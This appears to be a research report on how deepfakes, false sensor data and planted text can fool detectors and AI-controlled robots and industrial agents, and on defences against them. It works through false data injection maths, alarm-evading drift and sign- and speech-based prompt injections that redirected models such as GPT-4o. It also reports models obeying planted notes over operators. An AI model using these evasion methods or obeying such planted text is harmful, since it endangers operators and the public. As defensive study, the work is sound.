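Researchers often measure detectors by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Many detectors reach an AUC close to 1 on the datasets they were designed for. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on images, videos and audio recordings that had circulated in 2024. The best open-source detector, used as supplied, reached an AUC of 0.58. Average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets. One likely explanation is that the detectors had learned peculiarities of their training data that current fakes do not share.

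Poor tuning accounts for part of the gap, though. Further training had brought three open-source image detectors to between 61% and 69% accuracy on this benchmark, against 82% for the best commercial product. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, chose the training settings for one of the simple approaches more carefully and reached 81%, which still means misjudging nearly one picture in five.

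Regularly updating a detector helps it catch new fakes but does not guarantee good results on other material. The system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.915 on the benchmark's 1,975 images. On individual frames from FaceForensics++, a widely used older collection of manipulated face videos, its accuracy was only 31.1%. Accuracy depends on the mix of real and fake items, so the paper's preferred measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on real and on fake items. The system's balanced accuracy was 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A plant's operators would face the same problem because they have to set the alarm threshold before they know what kind of fake will arrive.

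Detection accuracy also depends heavily on subject matter. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that detectors built for faces did well on faces and much worse on general video. Two general-purpose detectors, DeMamba and D3, scored an AUC of around 0.94 on general video but only about 0.5 on faces. Another general-purpose detector, MM-Det, scored just 0.44 on one general dataset. A published score is therefore a weak guide for the tank, and an engineer would have to test the detector on pictures from that camera, including some taken at night and in fog.

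Results also vary from one video generator to another. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.52, 0.56 and 0.61 for three general video-classification networks across 11 generators. The best of them scored 0.76 on one generator and 0.27 on another. A score that far below 0.5 means the network usually rated real videos as more likely to be fake than the generated ones.

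Compression removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. The detector in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection* reached an AUC of about 0.92 on Celeb-DF, another collection of face videos, but its performance dropped noticeably under strong JPEG compression and severe resizing. A plant that compresses its camera streams to save bandwidth may therefore make deepfakes harder to detect.

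Computing power is a smaller obstacle at the tank than in many other systems, because the agent runs on a one-minute cycle and could use a slower, more accurate model. *Unmasking digital deceptions* calls real-time detection an open problem because the most accurate models need so much computing power. *FreqMamba* processes 172 frames a second on a mid-range graphics processor, but its AUC on an unfamiliar dataset is only 0.78.

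These benchmarks use fakes that already existed or came straight from a generator. An adaptive attacker could do better by running each fake through a copy of the detector and altering it until it passed. Hatami and colleagues report that small, calculated changes to speech have deceived speaker-recognition systems other than the one the attacker designed them for, even when played through the air. They also report that new generators can make a trained detector obsolete within months. A benchmark score therefore indicates a detector's likely performance against an attacker who does not try to evade it.

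### Where the industrial accuracy figures come from

The survey by Hatami and colleagues reports much better results in industrial settings, but the abstract of the paper it cites mentions neither industrial control systems nor MCP. According to the survey, neural networks combined with MCP messages detect deepfake intrusions in industrial control systems with up to 95% accuracy. It cites *Enhancing practicality and efficiency of deepfake detection*, by Balafrej and Dahmane (2024), whose abstract describes ways to make video deepfake detection faster and less computationally demanding. Balafrej and Dahmane evaluated their method on Celeb-DFv2 and DFDC, two general deepfake video datasets.

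The survey also reports that spectral analysis of audio was more than 95% accurate in simulations of noisy physical systems. It cites *Generative AI* (Gupta, Ding and colleagues, 2024) for this figure, but that paper is a literature review that used software to sort the abstracts of 1,319 publications into topics and did not test audio detectors.

In a third paper, *FL-TENB4*, Ha, El Azzaoui and Park (2025) came closer to plant conditions by designing a detector small enough to run on surveillance cameras. But they evaluated it in a simulation with FaceForensics++, so their results concern manipulated faces, not footage of machinery. None of the three papers gives a reason to expect 95% accuracy at an industrial site.

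### What an alarm is worth

Even a much better detector would cause trouble if it could shut down equipment by itself. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 99% of the fakes but also raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine inputs. Among a million inputs there are 100 fakes, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine inputs. The share of alarms that are correct is

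99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

The tank agent examines 1,440 pictures a day, so it would receive about 14 false alarms a day and one fake a week. If every alarm stopped the inflow, the tank would regularly run low for no reason. An attacker could also cut off the water by showing the camera an obvious fake.

Whether an automatic shutdown is still worthwhile depends on the costs. Let p be the share of correct alarms, L the loss that a justified shutdown prevents and C the cost of a needless one. A shutdown pays on average when

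p × L > (1 − p) × C.

At p ≈ 1%, L has to be about 100 times C. That may be true if a flood would endanger people and the pump can stop safely. But operators who see 14 needless shutdowns a day will probably bypass the detector.

Current detectors would do worse than the one in this example. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports a balanced accuracy of about 87% for images from social media. A detector that was right 87% of the time on both real and fake pictures would raise 187 false alarms a day at the tank, and only about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct.

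A second check greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table shows the results if every check has the first example's 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and the system acts only when all its checks raise an alarm.

| Checks that must agree | Fakes caught per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
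| One detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three independent checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

With two independent checks, the tank would have about one false alarm a week instead of 14 a day, and would miss only one more fake per million inputs. The improvement almost disappears if the checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two image detectors trained on the same faces might both raise false alarms because of fog or heavy compression. The level sensors are a better second check on the camera because fog doesn't affect them.

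The checks must also be independent of the attacker. If the picture and the level readings pass through the same compromised server, the second check will not raise an alarm, and the figures in the table no longer apply, however accurate each check was in testing.

Waiting for several suspicious pictures in a row is less effective than it seems, because fog that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a minute later. The estimate that three false alarms in a row would occur about once in two years at the tank assumes they are independent. Waiting for three also uses three of the roughly eight cycles before the water reaches the high limit.

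An engineer can also apply the detector only where a fake is more likely. If 1 in 100 voice messages asking for an unusually high inflow were fake, half of the same 99% detector's alarms would be correct. These messages would also be far fewer than the pictures, so someone could call the operator back each time. Hatami and colleagues likewise conclude that a detector should not make decisions on its own in a safety-critical system. At the tank, an alarm could hold the inflow at its last confirmed value while the agent requests a reading that does not pass through the same server.

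## How can false sensor readings pass as normal?

The tank's level sensors are a useful check on its camera only if their own readings are true. Detection software usually compares a reading with earlier readings, readings from other sensors or a model of the process. An attacker who knows which comparison the software makes can choose false values that pass it.

### Playing back a recording

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, hid some of its activity by replaying genuine sensor readings from moments earlier. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an early version that took over the controllers of the system protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and fed them in a loop to the plant's control program, so the operators' screens and software alarms showed normal operation. Meanwhile,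 it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, which raised the pressure and put more stress on the rotors.

The recording alone would not have been enough, because separate pressure controllers would have opened exhaust valves to release the gas. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the controllers' calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. The malware also had to falsify readings from the sensors on the pipes into and out of the centrifuges, where the blocked gas would otherwise have produced critical readings and set off an alarm. The attackers must have known the plant in great detail.

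In the usual account of Stuxnet, given in Communications of the ACM, the replay kept operators unaware of the damage. According to Langner, only the early version used the replay. The later version changed the rotors' speed and suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the last speed stored there. Any screen that used this memory would have shown a normal, constant value. Staff could have heard the difference, since the malware slowed the rotors from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120. Nobody outside the plant knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the damage done by either version is uncertain.

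If an attacker replayed recorded readings from the tank, the reported level would not respond when the agent raised the inflow. Engineers can detect such replays with physical watermarking, which adds small random changes to commands and looks for their effects in the readings. False readings are therefore harder to detect if they respond to commands as real ones would.

### Moving the estimate without changing the residual

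Grid operators calculate the condition of a power network from more measurements than they strictly need, and use the surplus to find faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. They used a simplified linear model,

z = Hx + e.

Here x is a list of n unknown state values, such as voltage angles, z is a list of m measurements, and e contains the measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each measurement depends on the state. The control centre estimates the state as

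x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, the difference between the measured values and those that the estimate predicts. If its overall size exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

Suppose an attacker adds a list of false changes, a, to the measurements, and chooses a = Hc, where c is any error they want in the estimate. The new estimate is

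x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The false readings shift the estimate by c but leave the residual unchanged, so they pass the check whenever the true readings would, however strict the threshold. Altering sensor readings so that the estimated state is wrong but the usual checks still pass is called false data injection.

The tank has one state value, its water level, which three sensors measure. H is therefore a column of three ones, and if the sensors are equally accurate, the estimate is the average of their readings.

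| Change to the readings | Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residuals (cm) | Overall size (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00, 4.01, 3.99 | 4.00 | 0, +1, −1 | 1.4 |
| All three lowered by 0.5 m | 3.50, 3.51, 3.49 | 3.50 | 0, +1, −1 | 1.4 |
| Only the first lowered by 0.5 m | 3.50, 4.01, 3.99 | 3.83 | −33, +18, +16 | 41 |
| The first two lowered by 0.5 m | 3.50, 3.51, 3.99 | 3.67 | −17, −16, +32 | 40 |

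The software can detect one lowered reading because it disagrees with the other two, but it detects nothing when all three are lowered. In the last row, two readings are false and the software raises an alarm. The correct reading has the largest residual, however, so a program that discards the most deviant reading would discard the only correct one.

To calculate a, the attacker has to know H. In a grid, H depends on the connections and electrical properties of the lines, and it changes with maintenance and equipment failures. Liu and colleagues note that normally only control centres have this information. At the tank, an attacker can work out H by guessing that the three level sensors measure the same level.

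The attacker also has to change the right measurements. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls k meters can always find an undetectable change if k > m − n. For the tank, m − n = 2, so the attacker needs all three sensors. In a grid, far fewer meters may be enough, because each reading depends on only a few state values. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, 10 meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state value.

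However, only some false values will stay hidden. For a 14-junction test grid with 54 measurements, *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) calculates that changes can stay hidden in only 13 independent directions, and the other 41 affect the residual. Liu and colleagues warn that their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids and that experienced operators may notice something odd.

### Drifting too slowly for an alarm

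A detector can also use the passage of time. It predicts the next level from its last estimate and the measured flows, and the residual is then the difference between the reading and this prediction. The detector corrects the prediction by a fraction of the residual, known as the gain. Since a slow fault may produce many small residuals, engineers can add these up in a cumulative-sum alarm. In each cycle the running total S becomes

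S = max(0, previous S + |r| − k),

where r is the residual and k is an allowance for ordinary errors. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the tank's detector runs once a minute with a gain of 0.5 and an allowance of 5 mm. An attacker lowers the readings of all three sensors by a further 1 mm each minute. Half of each residual remains after the correction, and the drift adds another millimetre:

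next r = 0.5 × r + 1 mm.

The size of the residual grows from 1 mm to 1.5 mm, then 1.75 mm, and settles at 2 mm. This is below the allowance, so S stays at zero however long the attack lasts. The agent keeps raising the inflow slightly to hold the apparent level at 4.0 m, while the true level rises by about 1 mm a minute. After 500 minutes, a little over eight hours, this rise has used up the 0.5 m safety margin.

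The calculation assumes that the flow readings are true, the model is exact and the sensors have no random noise. It also assumes that the agent holds the estimated level steady and that nobody looks at the tank.

A smaller allowance would catch this drift but cause false alarms. On a floor area of 50 m², 1 mm a minute corresponds to 50 litres a minute, or 0.83 litres a second. If the normal inflow is 40 litres a second, a flow meter that reads 2% wrong has almost the same effect on the residual as the attack. Telling them apart requires better flow meters or another source of information.

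### What generative models add

An attacker may not need to know H if they have a generative model. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who has no map of the grid and no knowledge of its detectors. The attacker can read and change only the compromised sensors, but has their past readings.

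The attacker's software first uses these readings to learn approximate relations between power flows and voltages. A generative adversarial network, the method behind the altered CT scans, then generates false values for the compromised sensors within each sensor's historical range. Its training also penalises values that break the learned relations. The false readings therefore change together plausibly, although they need not satisfy the grid's exact equations.

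Islam and colleagues tested this on the 300-junction grid with a year of hourly demand data, giving the attacker 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors. On average, the false readings evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time and two standard residual tests 83% and 86% of the time. They also distorted the control centre's picture of where electricity was in use, by 22% on the study's measure. Other attacks in the comparison either evaded detectors well or had a large effect, but none did both as successfully.

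The average over four levels of access is a poor guide to what an attacker who controls 10% of the sensors can achieve. The other sensors still report true values, which can conflict with the false ones. Islam and colleagues do not claim that evasion is guaranteed.

An attacker with an 84% evasion rate could still be caught during a long attack. If each hourly result were independent, the attacker would pass ten checks in a row only about 18% of the time. But the machine-learning detectors were set to flag 5% of genuine data, so ten ordinary hours would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Operators would have to notice that alarms had become more frequent.

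Many researchers studying water systems use recordings from SWaT, a small-scale treatment plant built for security research. The recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators over seven normal days and four days with attacks, according to *SRLR* (2025). *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes earlier work that used generative networks to produce sensor values detectors would miss. Other researchers calculated small changes to evade neural-network detectors on SWaT and WADI, another water testbed.

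High detection rates on these testbeds often come from tests on recorded attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), for example, reports that a neural network missed only 108 of 13,495 anomalous sequences from SWaT. The network also raised false alarms on 2% of normal sequences, which would be about 30 a day at the tank's rate of one check a minute.

Some recorded attacks are hard to detect even when they aren't adapted to evade the detector. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.832 on the SWaT dataset but 0.615 on WADI. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. The paper attributes the lower score partly to three of WADI's 15 attacks, which change readings by less than the normal noise.

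### Would an agent notice?

An agent often receives a summary instead of every measurement. If a false reading drifts slowly, the summary might say "level 4.0 m, steady", because rounding would hide a 2 mm difference between the measured and expected levels. However, the agent could check the maintenance log or request a measurement from another source.

Language models can be poor at using sensor values. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) gave models sensor data that was always correct, and found that readings given as numbers had almost no influence on their decisions. Such a model would be hard to mislead with false numbers, but only because it largely ignores numerical readings. In an example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), an agent retrieved the right data about factory machines but then copied wrong values into its own code, so its report listed normal readings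 as abnormal.

A model may do better with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real process. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) tested this combination on four SWaT attack scenarios. The combination detected all four, including a slow drift, whereas Isolation Forest, a conventional algorithm, detected one and missed the drift. But four scenarios are very few, and the comparison does not separate the language model's contribution from the twin's.

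*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) provides a more direct test, using a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations whose output the operator has limited. Each request is to lift some of these limits. Lifting them raises the voltage, which is unsafe if any point on the grid ends up more than 5% above its nominal voltage. The attacker can falsify all the data the solar installations report, but not the readings from customers' electricity meters.

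A conventional check estimated the state of the grid, looked for bad data and simulated the effect of each request. It would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests without an attack, but it approved 95% of them when given false data.

Xia then gave the decision to agents based on three Claude models. Their tools provided the same estimate, a summary of the simulated effects and up to 12 readings from customers' meters. The agents faced 174 unsafe requests under attack, and none of their decisions caused a violation. They checked the meters in 89% to 100% of all episodes, depending on the model, and often noticed that the voltages were higher than estimated.

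The agents did better than the conventional check, but they also had evidence that the check did not use. A script that followed a fixed procedure with the same tools also caused no violations under these attacks. In safe cases without an attack, the script allowed 87% of the extra solar output requested, compared with 68% to 76% for the agents. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the meters rather than the models' judgement.

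The agents' checks were also voluntary. When Xia added a note that verification was not required, the agents approved three of 87 unsafe requests. The smallest model approved two without reading a meter. Another model read 12 meters before approving the third, but all 12 were at the installations making the request, not where the simulation predicted the largest rise.

Even a perfect reader could not detect a complete false data injection from the measurements alone. False readings of 3.50 m, 3.51 m and 3.49 m are the same as those the tank's sensors would report if the water were at 3.5 m.

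### Independent readings and the limits of stealth

An independent sensor helps only if the software uses it properly. In Xia's simulation, requesting the solar installations' readings again barely helped, because the attacker falsified those readings too. Adding four customer-meter readings to the state estimate helped more, but the check still approved 32% of unsafe requests. When the software instead used the same four readings directly to recalculate whether the action was safe, it approved 8%. Xia had set both methods to reject about 10% of safe requests in a separate set of cases.

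The direct method works better in the tank example. Suppose the tank's three sensors report 3.5 m, an independent gauge correctly reads 4.0 m, and the agent wants to add 0.6 m of water. The average of the four readings is about 3.63 m, so the planned level appears to be a safe 4.23 m. If the software starts from the gauge reading instead, it calculates 4.6 m and rejects the action.

Xia also derives a limit on the damage. In the tank's terms, an approved action can raise the water to at most

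high limit + gauge error + prediction error.

If the gauge reads up to 2 cm low and the simulation underestimates the rise by up to 1 cm, the water cannot pass 4.53 m, no matter how false the other three sensors' readings are. This limit holds only if there is an independent reading and the attacker cannot manipulate the prediction.

Xia's simulation at first calculated the voltage rise from the output that the solar installations reported, so false reports made the rise look smaller. An attack designed for this weakness got 87% of unsafe requests through a check that used the independent meters. When Xia instead calculated the rise from the operator's own settings, tailored attacks succeeded 20% of the time. The check also rejected 22% of safe requests, though Xia had deliberately chosen requests close to the limit.

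Flow records can provide another check, as they could for the pumping station's agent. But the slow drift adds only 25 cubic metres to the tank over 500 minutes, while 1,200 cubic metres flow in. The flow meters would therefore have to be accurate to well within 2% and outside the attacker's control.

Detectors that learn normal behaviour from recordings do not need an exact model, but the recordings may already contain attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven such detectors on SWaT data. Three of the best detectors with clean training data deteriorated most when the training data included attack samples.

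Detectors may also give different results in simulation than on hardware. Sen, Bleser and Ulbig (2024), in *Digital Twin for Evaluating Detective Countermeasures in Smart Grid Cybersecurity*, ran the same attacks in a physical grid laboratory and its digital twin. The attacks manipulated commands but did not disguise the effects. A statistical detector flagged the disturbances in both settings, but rated some as more severe in the twin.

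Even a detector that a patient attacker can evade limits how fast the attack can proceed. In the drift example, the estimate moves each minute by the gain times the residual. If the cumulative-sum alarm stays silent for N minutes, the residuals can add up to at most kN + h, so the error in the estimate is at most

gain × (kN + h).

With a gain of 0.5, an allowance k of 5 mm and a threshold h of 20 mm, the error after an hour is at most 16 cm. The attacker needs at least 196 minutes to use up the 0.5 m margin without triggering an alarm. An operator who read an independent gauge every hour would therefore discover the false level in time, if the detector's model was accurate.

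## Can written words in the surroundings redirect a robot?

A sign in front of an agent's camera can give it instructions, as well as mislead it the way a false tank-level reading does. Several experiments since 2025 have shown that ordinary words on paper, in speech or in a description of the scene can change the commands a language model gives a robot. Most of these experiments used pictures or simulated robots, and none used industrial equipment.

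### From a sign to a movement

Words can take several routes to the model that plans a robot's actions. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can read a sign directly from the camera image. Other robots first extract the words with separate software. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) built three such routes for a small simulated robot running ROS 2, a common system for passing messages between a robot's components. One program reads text in images, another transcribes speech, and a third turns 360 distance readings from a laser scanner into a written summary of whether each of eight directions is clear or close to an obstacle.

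The planning model outputs a label such as "move to zone A", and fixed code converts the label into wheel speeds. That code can't detect whether the label came from the operator's command or from text on a sticker on a box.

In a pixel-level adversarial attack, the attacker calculates small changes to an image, or a printed patch, that push a network towards a wrong output. The pattern need not mean anything to a person, and changes in light or viewing angle often spoil its effect. A sign instead relies on the model's ability to read, so a model that reads better may be easier to attack. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CHAI* that this is why their signs worked better on unfamiliar pictures with GPT-4o than with InternVL2.5, a smaller open model.

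The two kinds of attack still overlap, because a sign's appearance also matters. In one example, a driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but obeyed the same word when the colours were slightly different.

### Printed signs

An attacker can't know exactly where a drone or car will be when its camera takes a picture. Burbano and colleagues therefore looked for signs that work on many pictures of a scene. For n pictures I₁ to Iₙ, they chose the sign π that maximised the number of pictures for which

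f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ.

Here π covers the words and their appearance, g adds the sign to the picture, and p is the model's usual prompt. The model's answer is f, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the number of times f matches yᵢ, divided by n.

Their software first used a language model to propose short phrases, with feedback on which earlier ones had failed. An optimiser then tried combinations of phrases and colours, concentrating on the most successful. They call the attacker "black-box", although the attacker knows the robot's system prompt and can query the model in advance.

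They tested the signs on three tasks. A drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing, a car had to brake for pedestrians, and a police drone had to find a particular car. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on pictures that were not used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
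| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer without any sign. In the driving task, the sign therefore added only 18 percentage points.

Burbano and colleagues also placed printed paper signs in view of a small robot car. The model examined each camera frame and issued commands such as "continue" or "stop". The attack's success rate, which counts changes in the model's decision rather than collisions, reached 87% under varying light and viewing angles. This is the most direct physical evidence in these studies because a camera on a real vehicle had to capture the printed signs.

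An attacker may not need an optimiser to write text that redirects a robot. For *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short notes in plain English and placed each in a real workspace with three baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. They gave photographs of the scene to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, and asked each model to plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket. The robot arm did not carry out any of the plans. The 5,670 trials tested each model on the 20 notes and a harmless control note, across three arrangements of objects and three versions of the operator's command, with ten repetitions of each combination.

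The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini and 5.0% with Qwen. The harmless note never caused the wrong action, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as a name for a basket. Notes presented as coming from an operator, a system update or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

A more detailed command did not protect the robot. Notes that announced a new sorting rule never worked when the operator simply named a basket. When the operator explained the original sorting rule, the same notes succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o.

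In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning referred to the note, so the attack did not depend on hidden text. Qwen mentioned notes less often than the other models, but it also rejected most of those it mentioned. In Samarakoon and colleagues' figures, Qwen complied in 90 trials and mentioned but rejected the note in about 345 others, a compliance rate of about 21%. The same calculation gives 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and say it complied every time it mentioned a note, which their own figures contradict.

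### Commands and false facts

In Dorzhiev's simulation, a robot had to drive to zone A while injected text told it to go to zone B. The test covered five models and three versions of the text, with 100 runs for each combination. A plain request to ignore earlier instructions never worked on Llama-3-8B or Qwen 2.5-7B, but succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs on the other three models. The other two versions, which imitated the formatting of a system message and of a prompt template, succeeded every time on four of the models, and in 93% and 61% of runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

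Larger models were not reliably more resistant. A Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters was as vulnerable as a Llama model with 70 billion, and both were more vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

The 61% result also shows that small samples can mislead, since DeepSeek had appeared 100% vulnerable after only five runs. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs. However, part of the drop from 100% to 61% doesn't reflect resistance to the attack, because the server answered too slowly in 15% of the runs and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. Repeating one sentence 100 times also measures only how consistently a model reacts to that sentence, not how many other sentences would work.

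The spoken version of the attack could work even when transcription was poor. Speech-recognition software transcribed one command with a word error rate of 92%, yet the robot still went to zone B in 29 of 30 runs. But the speech came from a computer file, so the test did not include a loudspeaker, a noisy room or a microphone. The visual test also used computer-made pictures.

Instead of giving commands, an attacker can change facts in the text that describes the scene to the planner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, changing facts such as an object's properties or location. The attacker needs influence over a component that produces the description, which is much more access than someone with a printed note has. The study assumes this access and does not test how an attacker would get it.

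In the AI2-THOR household simulator, an inserted command changed the plans of Qwen-3.6-Plus in only 6% of cases, but false facts with the same goal changed them in 100%. The figures for GPT-5.6-luna were 7% and 48%. A model that ignores injected commands may therefore still accept injected facts. But the false facts had to fit the rest of the description. In a separate test, the attack's success at the planning stage fell from 100% to 12.5% when the false information was in the wrong kind of field, and to 37.5% when the altered records were inconsistent with each other.

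Many of the altered plans failed when the simulated robot tried to carry them out, for example because an object was out of reach. Averaged over three simulators, the attack's success rate ranged from 79% to 99% across three models at the planning stage, but from 46% to 48% for the final outcome. These rates include only tasks that the robot completed correctly without an attack, which were between 25% and 70% of the total.

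Liu, Wang and colleagues also made a humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer. They wrote the description of the scene by hand because the planner received no camera images. The demonstration shows that false text can lead to physical movement, but not that an attacker could get the text into the robot through its sensors.

### Safe actions that nobody requested

Some of these attacks are meant to cause dangerous movement, such as landing a drone on a crowded roof. A filter that checks for people, collisions or excessive force could stop many of them. Longer sequences of harmful actions may also be harder to cause. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tried to make simulated kitchen robots break a mug and an egg, or put a knife in a microwave and close the door. When the attack text appeared among a robot's observations, the robot completed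 an average of 63% of the steps in the first task, but only 15% in the second, which had four dependent steps.

The researchers added the text directly to the list of observations, so the experiment does not test whether a robot would have read it through a camera. All 252 runs used GPT-4o-mini, and most conditions had five runs.

Other attacks replace the operator's task with a different one. Putting a banana in the red basket involves the same movements as putting it in the blue one, and driving to zone B may be as safe as driving to zone A. A filter for dangerous actions would approve either choice because it has no record of what the operator requested. Chepuri and Srivastava, whose signed missions address this gap, tested such changes on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the injected deviation in 109 of 240 trials.

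Checking that the robot finished its task may not reveal the attack either. In 13 of 30 attacked runs with a team of kitchen robots, the robots put the food in the fridge as requested and also achieved the attacker's goal.

False text given to one robot sometimes led another robot to act on it. One model planned for the whole team, using a single prompt that contained every robot's observations. When Nagaraja and colleagues added a false contamination notice to the first robot's observations, the second robot took part in the destruction in all five runs. When they added it only to the second robot's observations, the first never took part.

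They explain this by saying that the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reads the second robot's text. But the prompt contains both robots' observations, and the model receives all of it before writing any action. The order of the robots may well matter, but the experiment does not establish why.

### Warnings that keep a robot stopped

A robot should stop when someone shouts a genuine warning, and an attacker can exploit this. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, gave four models a household task, a computer-generated picture of the scene and a transcript of nearby speech. They inserted false warnings of one to five tokens into the transcript. An attacker could deliver such a warning through a hidden loudspeaker or by controlling the speech-recognition service, but the experiment used neither sound nor a robot.

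Averaged over all models and prompts, the most effective order to stop worked in 34% of trials. A false report of an overheating motor worked in 11%, and a false report of an approaching child in 2%. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to the picture, which shows that there is no child but doesn't show the inside of the motor.

The success rate reached 98.3% in conversations with several turns. Two different warnings were two to four times as effective as the same warning given twice, apparently because the models treated them as independent confirmation. But both came through the same microphone, so one attacker could have supplied both.

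Attackers can also stop a robot in other ways. False laser readings halted Dorzhiev's robot in all 30 runs, even when the way ahead was clear and only the other seven directions appeared blocked. Dorzhiev points out that an attacker with this access could also send motor commands directly, but false obstacles leave a log in which the stop looks justified. In the kitchen simulator, a false notice about a leaking fridge kept the robot from completing either its own task or the attacker's alternative in nine of ten runs.

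Making the robot more cautious makes this problem worse. As with automatic shutdowns, whether the robot should stop depends on how likely the warning is to be genuine, and on how harmful a missed hazard would be compared with a needless stop. A more cautious designer gives more weight to the harm from a missed hazard, so a fake warning can be less convincing and still stop the robot.

The attacker can also exploit the opposite response, which is to ignore warnings. Suppose the microphone picks up one genuine warning a month and the attacker plays ten false ones a day. Only about 1 in 300 warnings is genuine. Even if a missed hazard does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, ignoring every warning, including the real one, does less harm overall than stopping for each. Another source of evidence, such as a temperature sensor on the motor, would let the robot respond to the hazard without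 relying on the words.

Stopping can also cause harm. If a false warning shuts off the tank's inflow while consumers draw 40 litres a second, the 200 cubic metres in the tank will run out in 83 minutes.

### What the prompt-level defences cost

The easiest defence to add is another instruction in the model's prompt. Samarakoon and colleagues told their models to ignore any instructions visible in the scene. This reduced the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% with Gemini and from 5.0% to zero with Qwen, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% with GPT-4o. When the operator's command stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time.

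Having the same model check its plan in a separate call left attack success rates of 4.1% for GPT-4o, 2.9% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Covering all detected text in the photographs reduced every rate to zero.

None of these defences reduced performance on the fruit task when there was no attack, but that task didn't require the robot to read anything. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences may interfere with tasks that depend on shelf signs or medicine labels. At the tank, covering all text could hide the numbers on a gauge.

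Steinberg and Gal found that defensive prompts have a more serious drawback when the words might be a real warning. The prompts they tested included instructions to distrust all audio, to accept only a registered voice, to wait for several signals and to look for confirmation in the picture. Every instruction that made the attack less successful also made the model respond less to genuine hazards. Some models stopped less often but repeatedly acknowledged the warning or raised false alerts, which still kept them from working. Depending on the prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B behaved in one of these disruptive ways in 10% to 60% of trials with no attack.

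Moving the operator's commands to a separate text channel helped more consistently. With only background speech coming through the microphone, false warnings stopped the robot in 2% to 4% of trials, compared with 5% to 14% when the operator also spoke.

Dorzhiev put a filter in front of the model. The filter looks for suspicious words and patterns, blocks any message that names both zones, and sends other doubtful messages to a second language model. It stopped all the attacks it was designed for, but reworded or disguised versions got through in 58 of 570 trials. Nearly all of these used a synonym missing from the word list or an unusual spelling. The first stage classified them as clean, so the second model never examined them.

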